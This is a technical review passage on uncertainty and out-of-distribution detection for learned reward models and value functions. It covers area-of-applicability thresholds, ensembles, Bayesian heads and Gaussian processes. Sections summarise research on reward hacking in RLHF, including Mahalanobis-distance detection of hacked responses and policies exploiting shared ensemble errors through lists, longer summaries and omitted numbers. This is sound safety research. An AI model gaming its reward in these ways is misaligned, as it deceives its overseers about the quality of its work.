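The last step computes the same index for each training record, using the nearest record from a *different* fold, and takes the 95% quantile as the threshold. A and B have an index of 0.73 and C has 0.92. Three numbers are too few for a meaningful 95% quantile, so this example uses the largest, 0.92, as the threshold.

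Two new settings each differ from C by two standard deviations of one variable. At 200 degrees with the valve 40% open, the weighted point is (6, 1). The nearest record is C, at a distance of 4, and the index is 1.31, so this setting is outside the area of applicability. At 180 degrees with the valve 60% open, the weighted point is (2, 3). The distance to C is 2 and the index is 0.65, so this setting is inside. Without the weights, both settings would have an index of 1.02 and the threshold would be 1.14, so both would be inside.

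Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated prediction tasks covering Europe, with 25 to 100 sampled places each. They used 19 climate variables and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. At the 95% quantile, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. This agreement is partly a result of how they chose the quantile, since they picked the one of six candidates that gave the closest match. Errors outside the area were considerably larger, which the choice of quantile didn't guarantee. In one task, where the true values ran from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.07 inside and 0.38 outside, against a cross-validation error of 0.08. The dissimilarity index correlated with the size of the error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights.

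The choice of cross-validation folds matters when the data come in clusters. With 500 samples in 50 tight clusters, leaving out random samples gave a cross-validation error of 0.021, because a sample's neighbours stayed in the training set. Leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. Random folds also produced a much smaller area than whole-cluster folds. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each error estimate was roughly right within the area its threshold defined. But only the threshold from whole-cluster folds would help someone who needs predictions away from the clusters.

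These were favourable tests, because the climate variables determined the simulated values exactly. Meyer and Pebesma point out that distance will explain less of the error when the inputs predict the outcome poorly. They also concede that the weighting has no formal statistical justification.

### The same steps for a reward model

The features of the last hidden layer would replace temperature and valve opening, and a developer would compute their means and standard deviations over the training responses. The developer could measure a feature's importance by how much the score changes when the feature changes by one standard deviation, which is the size of its output weight times that standard deviation. The standard deviation then cancels, so each coordinate is the feature's difference from its mean times its output weight.

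This avoids a problem with the shuffling method. If a feature never varied in the training data, shuffling it changes nothing, so it gets an importance of zero. But a policy in training may well start to vary that feature, and the feature's output weight, left over from before the reward model's training, may be large. However, output weights miss features that the reward model doesn't use, even if annotators would care about them.

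The average distance between training responses can be used unchanged, but 100,000 responses form about 5 billion pairs, so it would have to be estimated from a random sample of pairs. Two answers to the same prompt are often near neighbours, so all answers to a prompt belong in the same cross-validation fold. If the developer wants to trust the scores on responses from a new policy, it would be better to leave out all the responses from one language model at a time.

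The developer also needs a substitute for the error itself, because nobody has measured a response's true score. The developer could use the share of comparisons the reward model gets wrong. If the method works, this share should be about the same inside the area as in cross-validation. The developer would need fresh comparisons at various distances to check this.

### Reward-hacked responses as outliers

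Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give the most direct evidence that distance in a reward model's features can reveal reward hacking. A policy hacks the reward when it gets a high learned score without the quality the score was meant to measure. Their reward model, InfoRM, has a narrow layer of 128 or 256 numbers between the language model and the score. During training, the layer's output is random, and a penalty keeps its distribution close to a standard normal one. This penalty limits how much information passes through the layer, so the reward model tends to keep only what helps it predict the annotators' choices.

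The researchers computed Mahalanobis distances in this layer, taking the mean and covariance from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. These distances are measured from the starting policy's responses and may differ from distances to the reward model's training data, although the two sets of responses are probably similar. The researchers trained policies from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and compared responses on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or went far off topic.

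In every combination of model and dataset, the hacked responses had markedly larger distances than the others. The paper shows this in histograms but gives no average distances or error rates for telling the two groups apart. It also uses the distance as a test for hacking. If the starting policy's features followed a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, a typical distance would be about 11.3, and only 1% of responses would exceed 13.0. Counting the responses beyond such a limit tracks the amount of hacking during training. The count stayed low early on and later rose sharply for policies trained on a standard reward model.

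The results depended on both the distance measure and the feature space. For Llama 2 on one dataset, the Euclidean distances of hacked and ordinary responses overlapped heavily, and nearly all the cosine distances were close to zero. In the features of a standard reward model, the outliers included both hacked and ordinary responses, so the Mahalanobis distance may not give the same result there.

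Miao and colleagues also explain why this distance should track the reward model's error. Suppose that the true score is $\boldsymbol\theta^\top\mathbf{h}$ for features $\mathbf{h}$, and that the comparisons determine the weights only up to $(\boldsymbol\theta-\hat{\boldsymbol\theta})^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma(\boldsymbol\theta-\hat{\boldsymbol\theta})\le B$. The largest possible overestimate is then

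$$\max_{\boldsymbol\theta}\,(\hat{\boldsymbol\theta}-\boldsymbol\theta)^\top\mathbf{h}=\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{h}^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{h}},$$

which is a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance if the features have a mean of zero. Here $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ should describe the *differences* between paired responses. The derivation replaces it with the covariance of single responses, on the assumption that the two responses in a pair are independent. They answer the same prompt, so this can't be quite right. Features that depend mostly on the prompt vary widely between responses but hardly at all within a pair, and the comparisons constrain their weights less than the distance implies.

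The researchers also tried subtracting a multiple of the distance from the score during training. With Llama 2 on prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers 39.2% of the time and those of a policy trained without the penalty 16.3% of the time. The rest were ties. On prompts that test helpfulness, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. GPT-4 both judged the answers and supplied the labels. The three kinds of hacking on its list are also easy to see, so these results don't establish that the distance would detect a fluent, relevant answer that is false.

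### Inside the hull and just beyond it

Li and colleagues argue that offline reinforcement learning is too cautious, since value functions are often accurate for untried actions that lie between tried ones. They prove a bound for very wide networks. If $x_i$ is the training point nearest to $x$, at distance $d$, then

$$|Q(x)-Q(x_i)|\le C\big(\sqrt{m\,d}+2d\big),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $m$ is the smaller of the lengths of $x$ and $x_i$. The bound has the same form inside and outside the hull. The hull matters only because $d$ can't exceed the width of the data there. The bound also limits how much the *estimate* changes, not how wrong it is. If the estimate at the nearest training point is 60 and the true value at $x$ is 20, an estimate of 60 at $x$ satisfies the bound perfectly.

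Their experiments partly fill this gap. In a simulated walk along a line, with 200 recorded steps and a reward that rose towards one end, the errors tended to be low inside the hull and near its edges. A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. They removed about a tenth of the log from two places on the way to the goal and compared three methods. Their own method keeps the learned distance $g$ below a threshold, CQL lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, and IQL learns values from logged actions only.

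| Log | Learned distance | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, first log | 80.6 → 33.2 | 65.2 → 10.7 | 70.4 → 10.2 |
| Medium maze, second log | 77.6 → 40.2 | 54.0 → 8.5 | 74.6 → 7.6 |
| Large maze, first log | 48.2 → 22.4 | 18.8 → 0 | 43.5 → 1.0 |
| Large maze, second log | 36.4 → 14.6 | 31.6 → 0 | 45.6 → 5.2 |

The method with the learned distance lost about half its score, while the others lost nearly all of theirs. But its results varied a lot between runs, and the 33.2 in the first row has a standard deviation of 27.3 over five runs. The comparison is also between whole algorithms, so it is only indirect evidence that values were accurate in the gaps.

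Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, compared estimated values with true ones on a simulated double pendulum with a single motor and a million logged steps. For the two most common states in the log, they estimated the value of every action from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, then ran the simulator to find the true values. In one state the best action lay in a gap between logged actions, and in the other just outside the logged range. An existing method that keeps the policy close to logged actions misjudged the values in both regions. Their own method, which trains the value of a slightly altered action towards that of the logged one, was close to the truth in most places. The test covered only two states of a one-motor system, but the method also averaged 70.7 on 12 standard robot tasks, against 64.1 for Li and colleagues'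 method.

Yao and colleagues add a limited amount of noise to logged actions instead of computing a hull, because they consider an exact computation impractical. Their success is therefore evidence only for trusting estimates a short distance from the data. They describe estimating values for actions far from the data as an open problem.

### How each kind of failure shows

The first kind, feature collapse, occurs when a network gives unlike inputs nearly the same features. A sound proof and a false one with the same headings and phrases might both have features of (2, 1). The distance between them in feature space is then zero and their scores are equal, so the false proof looks familiar and good. A narrow layer like InfoRM's may make this more likely, because it is designed to discard information.

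Collapse doesn't show in the distances, so a developer has to look for it. One way is to put errors into good responses, for example by changing the numbers in a calculation, and check whether the features change. Another is to measure the distance in a second space, such as an earlier layer or a different model's features, and have people read the responses that are far from the training data in one space but close to it in the other.

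The convex hull has the opposite problem. Balestriero and colleagues found that it excludes almost every new point when there are many dimensions. Suppose there are 4,096 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. A new point lies about 64 units from the centre. Projected onto the line from the centre to that point, the training points follow a standard normal distribution, and the largest of 100,000 projections is only about 4.4. The hull therefore ends far short of the new point, even though the new point comes from the same distribution as the training data. Nearest-neighbour distances are also uninformative here, because a typical training point is about 90 units from the new point and the nearest of the 100,000 is still about 87 units away.

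Real features are correlated and vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, which is probably why Bonnasse-Gahot found most test points inside the convex hull of the training data in the last hidden layer. A developer can check whether a distance measure works in a given feature space by applying it to held-out examples from the same source as the training data. The measure is useless in that space if it marks nearly all of these examples as far away, or gives them all about the same distance as deliberately strange inputs.

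A case can be far from the data and still get the right score. Meyer and Pebesma note that outside their method's area of applicability, the error is unknown but not necessarily large. To see whether a threshold is rejecting good cases, a developer can have people judge a sample of the rejected ones. If the scores are as accurate for those cases as for the accepted ones, the threshold is rejecting usable cases without improving accuracy. An overly strict threshold can also lower performance a lot. Li and colleagues varied the threshold for a simulated one-legged robot, which scored 98.6 with the usual setting, the middle of the distances in the log. Tightening the threshold to the 30% quantile cut the score to 44.6, and loosening it to the largest distance in each batch of data cut it to 32.9.

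## Putting an error bar on a learned reward or value

Many decisions depend on how large an error is likely to be, which distance from the training data can't show by itself. Suppose a reward model scores one answer 7.4 and another 6.8. Whether the first is likely to be better depends on whether such scores are typically off by 0.1 or by 3. Most methods for estimating the error measure how much scores for the new case differ across a range of models that all fit the training data. If the range leaves out plausible models that would have disagreed, the error bar is too narrow.

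### A Bayesian linear head

The easiest method to analyse keeps the network fixed up to its last hidden layer and treats only the final weights as uncertain. The score of a response with features $\mathbf{z}$ is $\boldsymbol\theta^\top\mathbf{z}$. Before seeing any comparisons, the developer assumes that the weights are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a variance of $1/\lambda$. The comparisons then narrow this distribution. The exact result has no simple formula, so developers use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights, with a spread that matches the curvature of the loss there. The standard deviation of the score is then

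$$u(\mathbf{z})=\sqrt{\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{z}},\qquad \mathbf{H}=\lambda\mathbf{I}+\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{d}_i^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The weight $w_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for the annotator's choice.

This formula is the simple kriging variance with a linear covariance function. If the final weights have variance $1/\lambda$, the scores of two responses with features $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ have covariance $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{b}/\lambda$. Treat each comparison as a measurement of the score difference $\boldsymbol\theta^\top\mathbf{d}_i$, with a noise variance of 1, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{D}$. The measurements have covariance matrix $\mathbf{C}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{D}^\top/\lambda+\mathbf{I}$, and their covariances with the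 target are $\mathbf{c}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}/\lambda$. Without data, the target's variance is $\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{z}/\lambda$. The kriging variance is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{z}}{\lambda}-\mathbf{c}^\top\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{c}
=\mathbf{z}^\top\Big[\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{I}-\tfrac{1}{\lambda^2}\mathbf{D}^\top\big(\mathbf{I}+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{D}\mathbf{D}^\top\big)^{-1}\mathbf{D}\Big]\mathbf{z}
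=\mathbf{z}^\top\big(\lambda\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{D}^\top\mathbf{D}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{z}.$$

The last step uses a standard matrix identity, and the result is $u(\mathbf{z})^2$ with every $w_i$ equal to 1. In the full formula, each comparison has noise variance $1/w_i$, which is at least 4, because a single choice between two answers gives little information about the size of the gap between them.

If $\lambda$ is 1, each comparison has a weight of 1, and annotators have judged 100 pairs that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second, then $\mathbf{H}$ is diagonal with entries 101 and 1. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.00, because no comparison tested the second feature. A response with features (10, 0) also has an uncertainty of 1.00, because any error in the first feature's weight is multiplied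 by ten, even though that direction is well tested. This covariance function has no sill, so the uncertainty keeps growing in proportion to the length of the feature vector, which suits a network whose score extrapolates linearly.

The difference between two scores can be much less uncertain than either score. For example, two answers to the same prompt might have features (1, 5) and (0, 5), where the second feature depends only on the prompt. Each score has an uncertainty of about 5, but the second feature cancels in the difference, which has an uncertainty of 0.10. A developer who compares the two error bars would conclude that the ranking is very uncertain when it is nearly certain.

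The main weakness is that the formula depends on the response only through its features, so it can't detect feature collapse. A false proof with the features (1, 0) would get an uncertainty of 0.10. The formula also assumes that the true score is linear in these features. If the developer leaves out the weights $w_i$, as *RewardUQ* does to save computation, the error bar no longer depends on the annotators' choices. It would be the same whether they all agreed or contradicted each other on every pair, a weakness shared by kriging variance.

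### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble consists of $K$ models trained for the same job from different random starting weights, sometimes with a different random resample of the data for each. The average score serves as the estimate, and the standard deviation across members serves as the uncertainty:

$$u(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x)-\bar r(x)\big)^2}.$$

Each ensemble member can be a complete model, but this takes a lot of computing resources. It takes less if the members share one language model and each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's layers. It takes the least if each member has only its own head, a small network that turns the shared features into a score.

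Dropout can estimate uncertainty with only one model. It switches off a random part of a layer's signals, normally only during training. If developers leave it on at prediction time, the score varies between passes, and they use the standard deviation over several passes as the uncertainty.

These methods can disagree completely about which responses are uncertain. In the example with two features, suppose every head in a linear ensemble has learned a first weight of 1 from the comparisons. The second weights received no training signal, so they keep their random starting values, which have a standard deviation of 1. For dropout, suppose a single head has weights of 1 and 0, each feature has a 10% chance of being dropped, and the remaining signals are scaled up to compensate.

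| Features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble of linear heads | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dropout | 0.33 | 0 | 3.33 |

The ensemble detects the untested feature but misses the extreme response, because its heads agree exactly on the first weight. Resampling the data for each head would create some disagreement there. Dropout misses the untested feature, and its 0.33 for the familiar response wouldn't shrink with a million more comparisons if the first weight stayed at 1. This is because dropout measures how much each feature contributes to the score, not how well the data support that contribution.

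Reward models in an ensemble can also give very different scores while agreeing on every comparison, because preference data leave the overall level of the scores undetermined. If one member scores two answers 3 and 2, and another scores them −4 and −5, both put the first answer 1 point higher, but their scores for each answer are 7 points apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty to the loss to pull the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles. It also penalises heads for moving away from their random starting weights, since the usual penalty on large weights would pull all the heads towards zero and erase their disagreement.

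### What the disagreement depends on

For very wide networks, theory gives an exact account of why ensemble members disagree. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, use it to study value functions, but it also covers ordinary regression. If member $k$ starts as the random function $f_k^0$ and then trains on inputs $X$ with labels $\mathbf{y}$, its prediction at a new point $x$ is

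$$f_k(x)=\mathbf{a}(x)^\top\mathbf{y}+\Big[f_k^0(x)-\mathbf{a}(x)^\top f_k^0(X)\Big].$$

The weights $\mathbf{a}(x)$ depend on the architecture and the inputs, and are the same for every member. So is the first term, which means that all the disagreement comes from the bracket. The bracket is the error in predicting the member's starting function at $x$ from its values at the training points. An ensemble of this kind therefore does something close to kriging on random functions, and its disagreement is never less than the kriging variance for those functions. As with kriging, the labels don't affect it. (Ordinary networks are narrower, and their features do change in response to the labels.)

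Ensemble members will therefore agree wherever their starting functions are easy to predict from the training points. If the starting functions are nearly straight lines across a gap in the data, the points on either side determine them, and the disagreement vanishes in the middle of the gap. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, saw this in a one-input regression with several clusters of data, where a ten-member ensemble had low uncertainty between the clusters.

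One common remedy adds a fixed random function $g$ to each member. Training makes the rest of the member cancel $g$ at the data, and whatever it fails to cancel elsewhere remains as disagreement. The usual choice for $g$ is a small random ReLU network, but this was almost linear across the whole range, so the members still disagreed little between clusters of data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced it with a sum of many random cosine waves, chosen so that the correlation between $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ is about $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$. The disagreement then grew with distance from the data, as it does in a Gaussian process.

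The developer has to choose $\ell$, which corresponds to kriging's range parameter. Diaz-Bone and colleagues suggest tuning it or using knowledge of the problem, and they recommend this correlation only where straight-line distance is a meaningful measure of similarity. Developers of ordinary ensembles also make this choice, usually without knowing what they have chosen, because the architecture and starting weights determine how the members vary.

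### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to attach an error bar to a reward model:

| Method | What varies | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on fixed features | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of adapter weights | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks before the final layer | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | The weights of the final layer | 32 billion |

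The dropout version uses an implicit reward model, whose scores come from the language model's own probabilities. The researchers tuned every method on about 62,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, trained it again on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on the RewardBench benchmark. Some models started from Qwen 3, a family of general language models, and others from versions of Qwen 3 that the company Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

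The test treats a prediction as confident if the two responses' score intervals don't overlap. With $T$ correct and $F$ wrong predictions, of which $T_c$ and $F_c$ are confident, the overall mark is

$$\frac{T_c}{T+0.2F}-\frac{F_c}{F+0.2T}.$$

A model with 80 correct predictions, 40 of them confident, and 20 wrong ones, 2 of them confident, scores $40/84-2/36=0.42$. The researchers also measured how far, on average, the actual frequency of a preference fell outside the predicted bounds, counting zero when it fell inside. On its own, this measure favors vague predictions, because bounds of 0% and 100% are never wrong. The overall score counteracts this by giving zero to a model that is never confident.

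The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Both methods that use fixed features did much better starting from a Skywork reward model than from the general Qwen 3 models. On the Qwen 3 models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. The head ensemble's bounds also became much less reliable on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

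Starting from a reward model helps, but the error bar doesn't account for mistakes in that model's features. The features come from 26 million earlier comparisons, while the matrix $\mathbf{H}$ contains only the comparisons used to train the head. The intervals also need separate scaling for each method. They extend two standard deviations either side of the score for the head ensemble and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head, so an uncertainty of 0.5 from one method can't be compared with 0.5 from another. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out tests in which a policy trains against the scores, which is where responses move furthest from the comparisons.

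### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement can reveal only the errors on which the members differ. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and a part of its own with a standard deviation of 0.3. Five members will show a disagreement of about 0.3, but their average score has an error of

$$\sqrt{1^2+0.3^2/5}\approx 1.01.$$

Adding members estimates the 0.3 more precisely and leaves the error at about 1.

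Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from a shared base model. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times with different seeds. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two of these models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. When one model chose a summary because of an error, models with the same pretraining seed tended to share that error, and they scored the summary higher than models from other pretraining runs did.

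An ensemble with different pretraining seeds should therefore catch more errors than one with different fine-tuning seeds. The researchers tested this by using five-member ensembles to choose summaries, then using a larger reward model to compare each choice with a summary from the starting policy. The chosen summary scored higher 90% of the time for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble, and 85.3% on average for single reward models. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors, but a language model not trained on those data also ranked both ensembles above single models.

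Even the pretraining ensembles missed large errors that their members shared. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Yet when a policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, and the same happened with three of the five members individually. In summarization, training for quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them short and led the policy to leave out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the members rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the data, where members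 can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

These experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters, but the problem probably persists in larger ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in reward models to the language models they are built from. Developers usually build an ensemble by putting several heads or adapters on one base model, so its members have even more in common than those of Eisenstein and colleagues' fine-tuning ensembles.

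Ensemble members can also share an error that comes from the labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. On a collection of geometry problems left out of training, such a model's errors were much larger than on familiar problems, where they were centred on zero. An ensemble might detect this kind of error. But on partial solutions written by a policy, the scores were too high on average for both familiar and unfamiliar problems. The paper attributes this bias to uncertainty about the policy. If an ensemble were trained on the same labels, every member would probably have the same bias.

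### Gaussian processes over value functions

A value function's data have a different form, because nobody observes a value directly. Yaakov Engel, Shie Mannor and Ron Meir showed in 2003 how to fit a Gaussian process anyway. They rearranged the Bellman equation so that each reward becomes a noisy measurement of a difference between two values:

$$r_t=V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})+\text{noise}.$$

If $\mathbf{G}$ is the matrix that turns a list of values into these differences, the kriging formulas still apply, with $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{c}$ in place of $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{C}\mathbf{G}^\top+\tau^2\mathbf{I}$ in place of $\mathbf{C}$. The variance of the value at a state is

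$$k(s,s)-(\mathbf{G}\mathbf{c})^\top\big(\mathbf{G}\mathbf{C}\mathbf{G}^\top+\tau^2\mathbf{I}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{G}\mathbf{c}.$$

Suppose the values of states A and B are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent moves once from A to B and observes the reward without noise. The reward equals $V(A)-0.9V(B)$, which had a variance of 1.81 before the move. Observing it reduces the variance of $V(A)$ to $1-1/1.81=0.45$, which is a standard deviation of 0.67. A's value remains uncertain because the agent has learned only how it relates to B's value. If B had ended the episode, its value would have been zero and the agent would have known A's value exactly.

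The method assumes a fixed policy, independent noise and a correlation model chosen in advance. The original version also assumes that each action has only one possible next state. Random next states make the noise in successive rewards correlated, and Engel and colleagues later changed the model to allow for this.

The correlation model controls the predictions far from the data, as in kriging. Goumiri, Priest and Schneider (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Dual Kernels*, compared the Gaussian correlation model with two derived from very wide neural networks. They simulated a simple machine, gave each model 11 measurements at settings from 0.1 to 4, and had it predict up to 9. The Gaussian model's prediction returned to its mean of zero, while the network models' predictions continued the trend and came closer to the truth. Goumiri and colleagues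 caution that this doesn't make the network models better in general, since their assumptions happened to suit the example. The error bars of all three models grew sharply with distance, which an ordinary network doesn't do by itself. The network models also did at least as well as the Gaussian one in mountain car, a standard test in which an agent must back a weak car up one slope to gain enough speed to climb another.

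### How uncertainty passes back through time

Uncertainty about distant states affects the value estimate of every state that leads to them. The error in a value estimate is a discounted sum of local errors, one for each later step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the first three steps from some state are familiar, with local errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. After that, the path continues forever through unvisited states, where each local error has a standard deviation of 1.

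If the local errors are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its discount:

$$0.1^2\,(1+0.9^2+0.9^4)+\frac{0.9^6}{1-0.9^2}=0.025+2.797=2.82.$$

If they all move together, as when the model overrates every unvisited state at once, the standard deviations add instead:

$$0.1\,(1+0.9+0.9^2)+\frac{0.9^3}{1-0.9}=0.27+7.29=7.56.$$

| Standard deviation of the first state's value | Independent errors | Errors that move together |
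|---|---|---|
| Path ends after the three familiar steps | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Path continues into unvisited states | 1.68 | 7.56 |

An agent may have visited the first state thousands of times and still have an unreliable estimate of its value. Measuring distance from the training data would not reveal this, because the state, the action and the next two steps are all familiar.

*Mind Dreamer* (2026) proves that the variance of independent errors is discounted by $\gamma^2$ per step. With a discount of 0.99 and equally large local errors at every step, the total variance is about 50 times that of one step if the errors are independent, so the standard deviation is about 7 times as large. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 100 times as large. A neural network probably falls between these extremes, because the same weights produce the estimates for all states, and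 an error in one weight can raise many of them together.

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, turned the independent case into an equation that an agent can learn in the same way as a value function:

$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[u(s',a')\big].$$

Here $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, which depends only on data about that state and action, and $u$ is an upper bound on the variance of $Q(s,a)$. Their version has a fixed number of steps and no discount. With a discount, the second term gets a factor of $\gamma^2$. The proof assumes that rewards have known limits. It also assumes that the agent can't return to a state within an episode, which keeps uncertainty about one step separate from uncertainty about later ones.

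They give an example of why variances should be added. One action leads to a single reward with variance $\sigma^2$, and another leads to a chain of $H$ independent rewards, each with variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ tries of each action, both value estimates have variance $\sigma^2/n$. A method that adds standard deviations along the chain would overstate the second action's uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. With ten steps, the factor is about 3.2, and the agent would have to try the second action ten times as often as the first before the two seemed equally certain.

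The bound can also be much too wide. The local uncertainty is the variance of the estimated mean reward plus

$$Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mathbb{E}\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)},$$

where $\hat P$ is the agent's uncertain estimate of the chance of reaching $s'$ and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. Take two possible next states, each with an estimated chance of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, and let $Q_{\max}$ be 10. The sum is 0.04 and the whole term is 4, a standard deviation of 2. If the two next states happen to be equally good, it makes no difference which one follows, and the correct contribution is zero. In a network with shared weights, on the other hand, errors can move together and the variance can exceed what the equation gives. So outside small problems, the equation's output is neither a tight estimate nor a guaranteed bound.

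### Ensembles of value functions

An ensemble can handle errors that move together without a formula for their correlation. Each member learns from its own estimates, with the target

$$y_k=r+\gamma\,Q_k(s',a').$$

When one ensemble member overestimates the value of unvisited states and another underestimates it, both errors carry back along the path to earlier states. The members' value estimates at the first state then differ about as much as their predictions of the whole future.

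Many algorithms instead train all the members on one shared target, such as the reward plus the discounted value of the members' mean minus their standard deviation. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that this seemingly cautious target can produce estimates that are too high, because lowering a value at one place can raise the network's prediction at another. For example, a straight line through the values at positions 0 and 1 predicts twice the second value minus the first at position 2. Suppose the members' values have a standard deviation of 1 at position 0 and 0.1 at position 1. With shared targets, the training values fall by those amounts, and the prediction at position 2 rises by $1-0.2=0.8$. Every member fits the same line, so there is no standard deviation left to subtract at position 2. With independent targets, and independent errors at the two positions, the members' predictions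 at position 2 have a standard deviation of about 1.02, and subtracting it at the end can only lower the estimate.

To see how often this could happen, the researchers generated 1,000 small random datasets and computed the penalty for linear value functions. In 221 of them, the shared-target penalty was a bonus for at least one state and action. They then tested both kinds of target on the simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using fixed logs. The robot failed completely with shared targets. With independent targets and 64 members, it scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two logs from the large maze, against 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL, which learns values from logged actions only. With four members, it scored 46.8 and 58.2. On easier tasks, whose logs contain a narrow range of behaviour, going from 4 members to 64 made no noticeable difference.

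Even with independent targets, the disagreement wasn't trustworthy everywhere. On logs containing only expert behaviour, the method also needed a term that lowers the values of actions outside the log. Ghasemipour and colleagues think this is because the ensemble members were never trained on poor actions and so have no data from which to predict their value. Training 64 separate networks was also slow, running at 11% of the speed of training one. The team tried three designs that reduce computation by sharing most of their weights, but all three were unreliable in the mazes.

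Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report better results from a design of this kind. All members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member adjusts it with two vectors of its own. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each member adds only 512. The reported scores on standard robot tasks match or beat those of the best earlier methods, with little more computation than a single network needs. However, the method trains every member on the same target, the lowest member's estimate. The scores show that the method can produce good policies, but they aren't evidence that disagreement among its members measures the error in a value.

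Taking the lowest estimate also ignores how errors at different actions are related. Suppose one ensemble member estimates the values of two actions as 8 and 4, and another estimates them as 4 and 8. The lowest estimate for each action is 4, so a policy that picks either with equal chance gets a value of 4. But both members' estimates give that policy a value of 6, and neither member rates both actions at 4. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) instead describe the uncertainty in a state by a set of plausible lists of action values, and use the worst list in the set. If the set is a box, this is the same as taking the lowest estimate for each action. An ellipsoid fitted to sampled lists can represent that when one action is overrated, another is underrated. Their method did better than the ensembles they compared it with, both on small problems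 and on problems with continuous states.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues found a different problem in passing uncertainty back through time, caused by the fixed random functions that keep members apart. When a member containing $g$ trains on the Bellman equation, its trainable part in effect learns from the reward

$$r+\gamma\,g(s',a')-g(s,a).$$

If the true reward is 0, $g$ is 0.5 at the present step and −0.8 at the next, and the discount is 0.9, the trainable part receives a reward of −1.22. This noise spreads through the value estimates. Their remedy uses three networks. One learns the value from the true rewards alone, another learns to cancel $g$ at visited states, and the third carries whatever remains uncancelled back along the path. They tested it on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole, controlled by a partly trained policy. For every setting of $\ell$ they tried, the split version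 was better at identifying states the policy seldom visits, and its uncertainty tracked the actual error of the values more closely.

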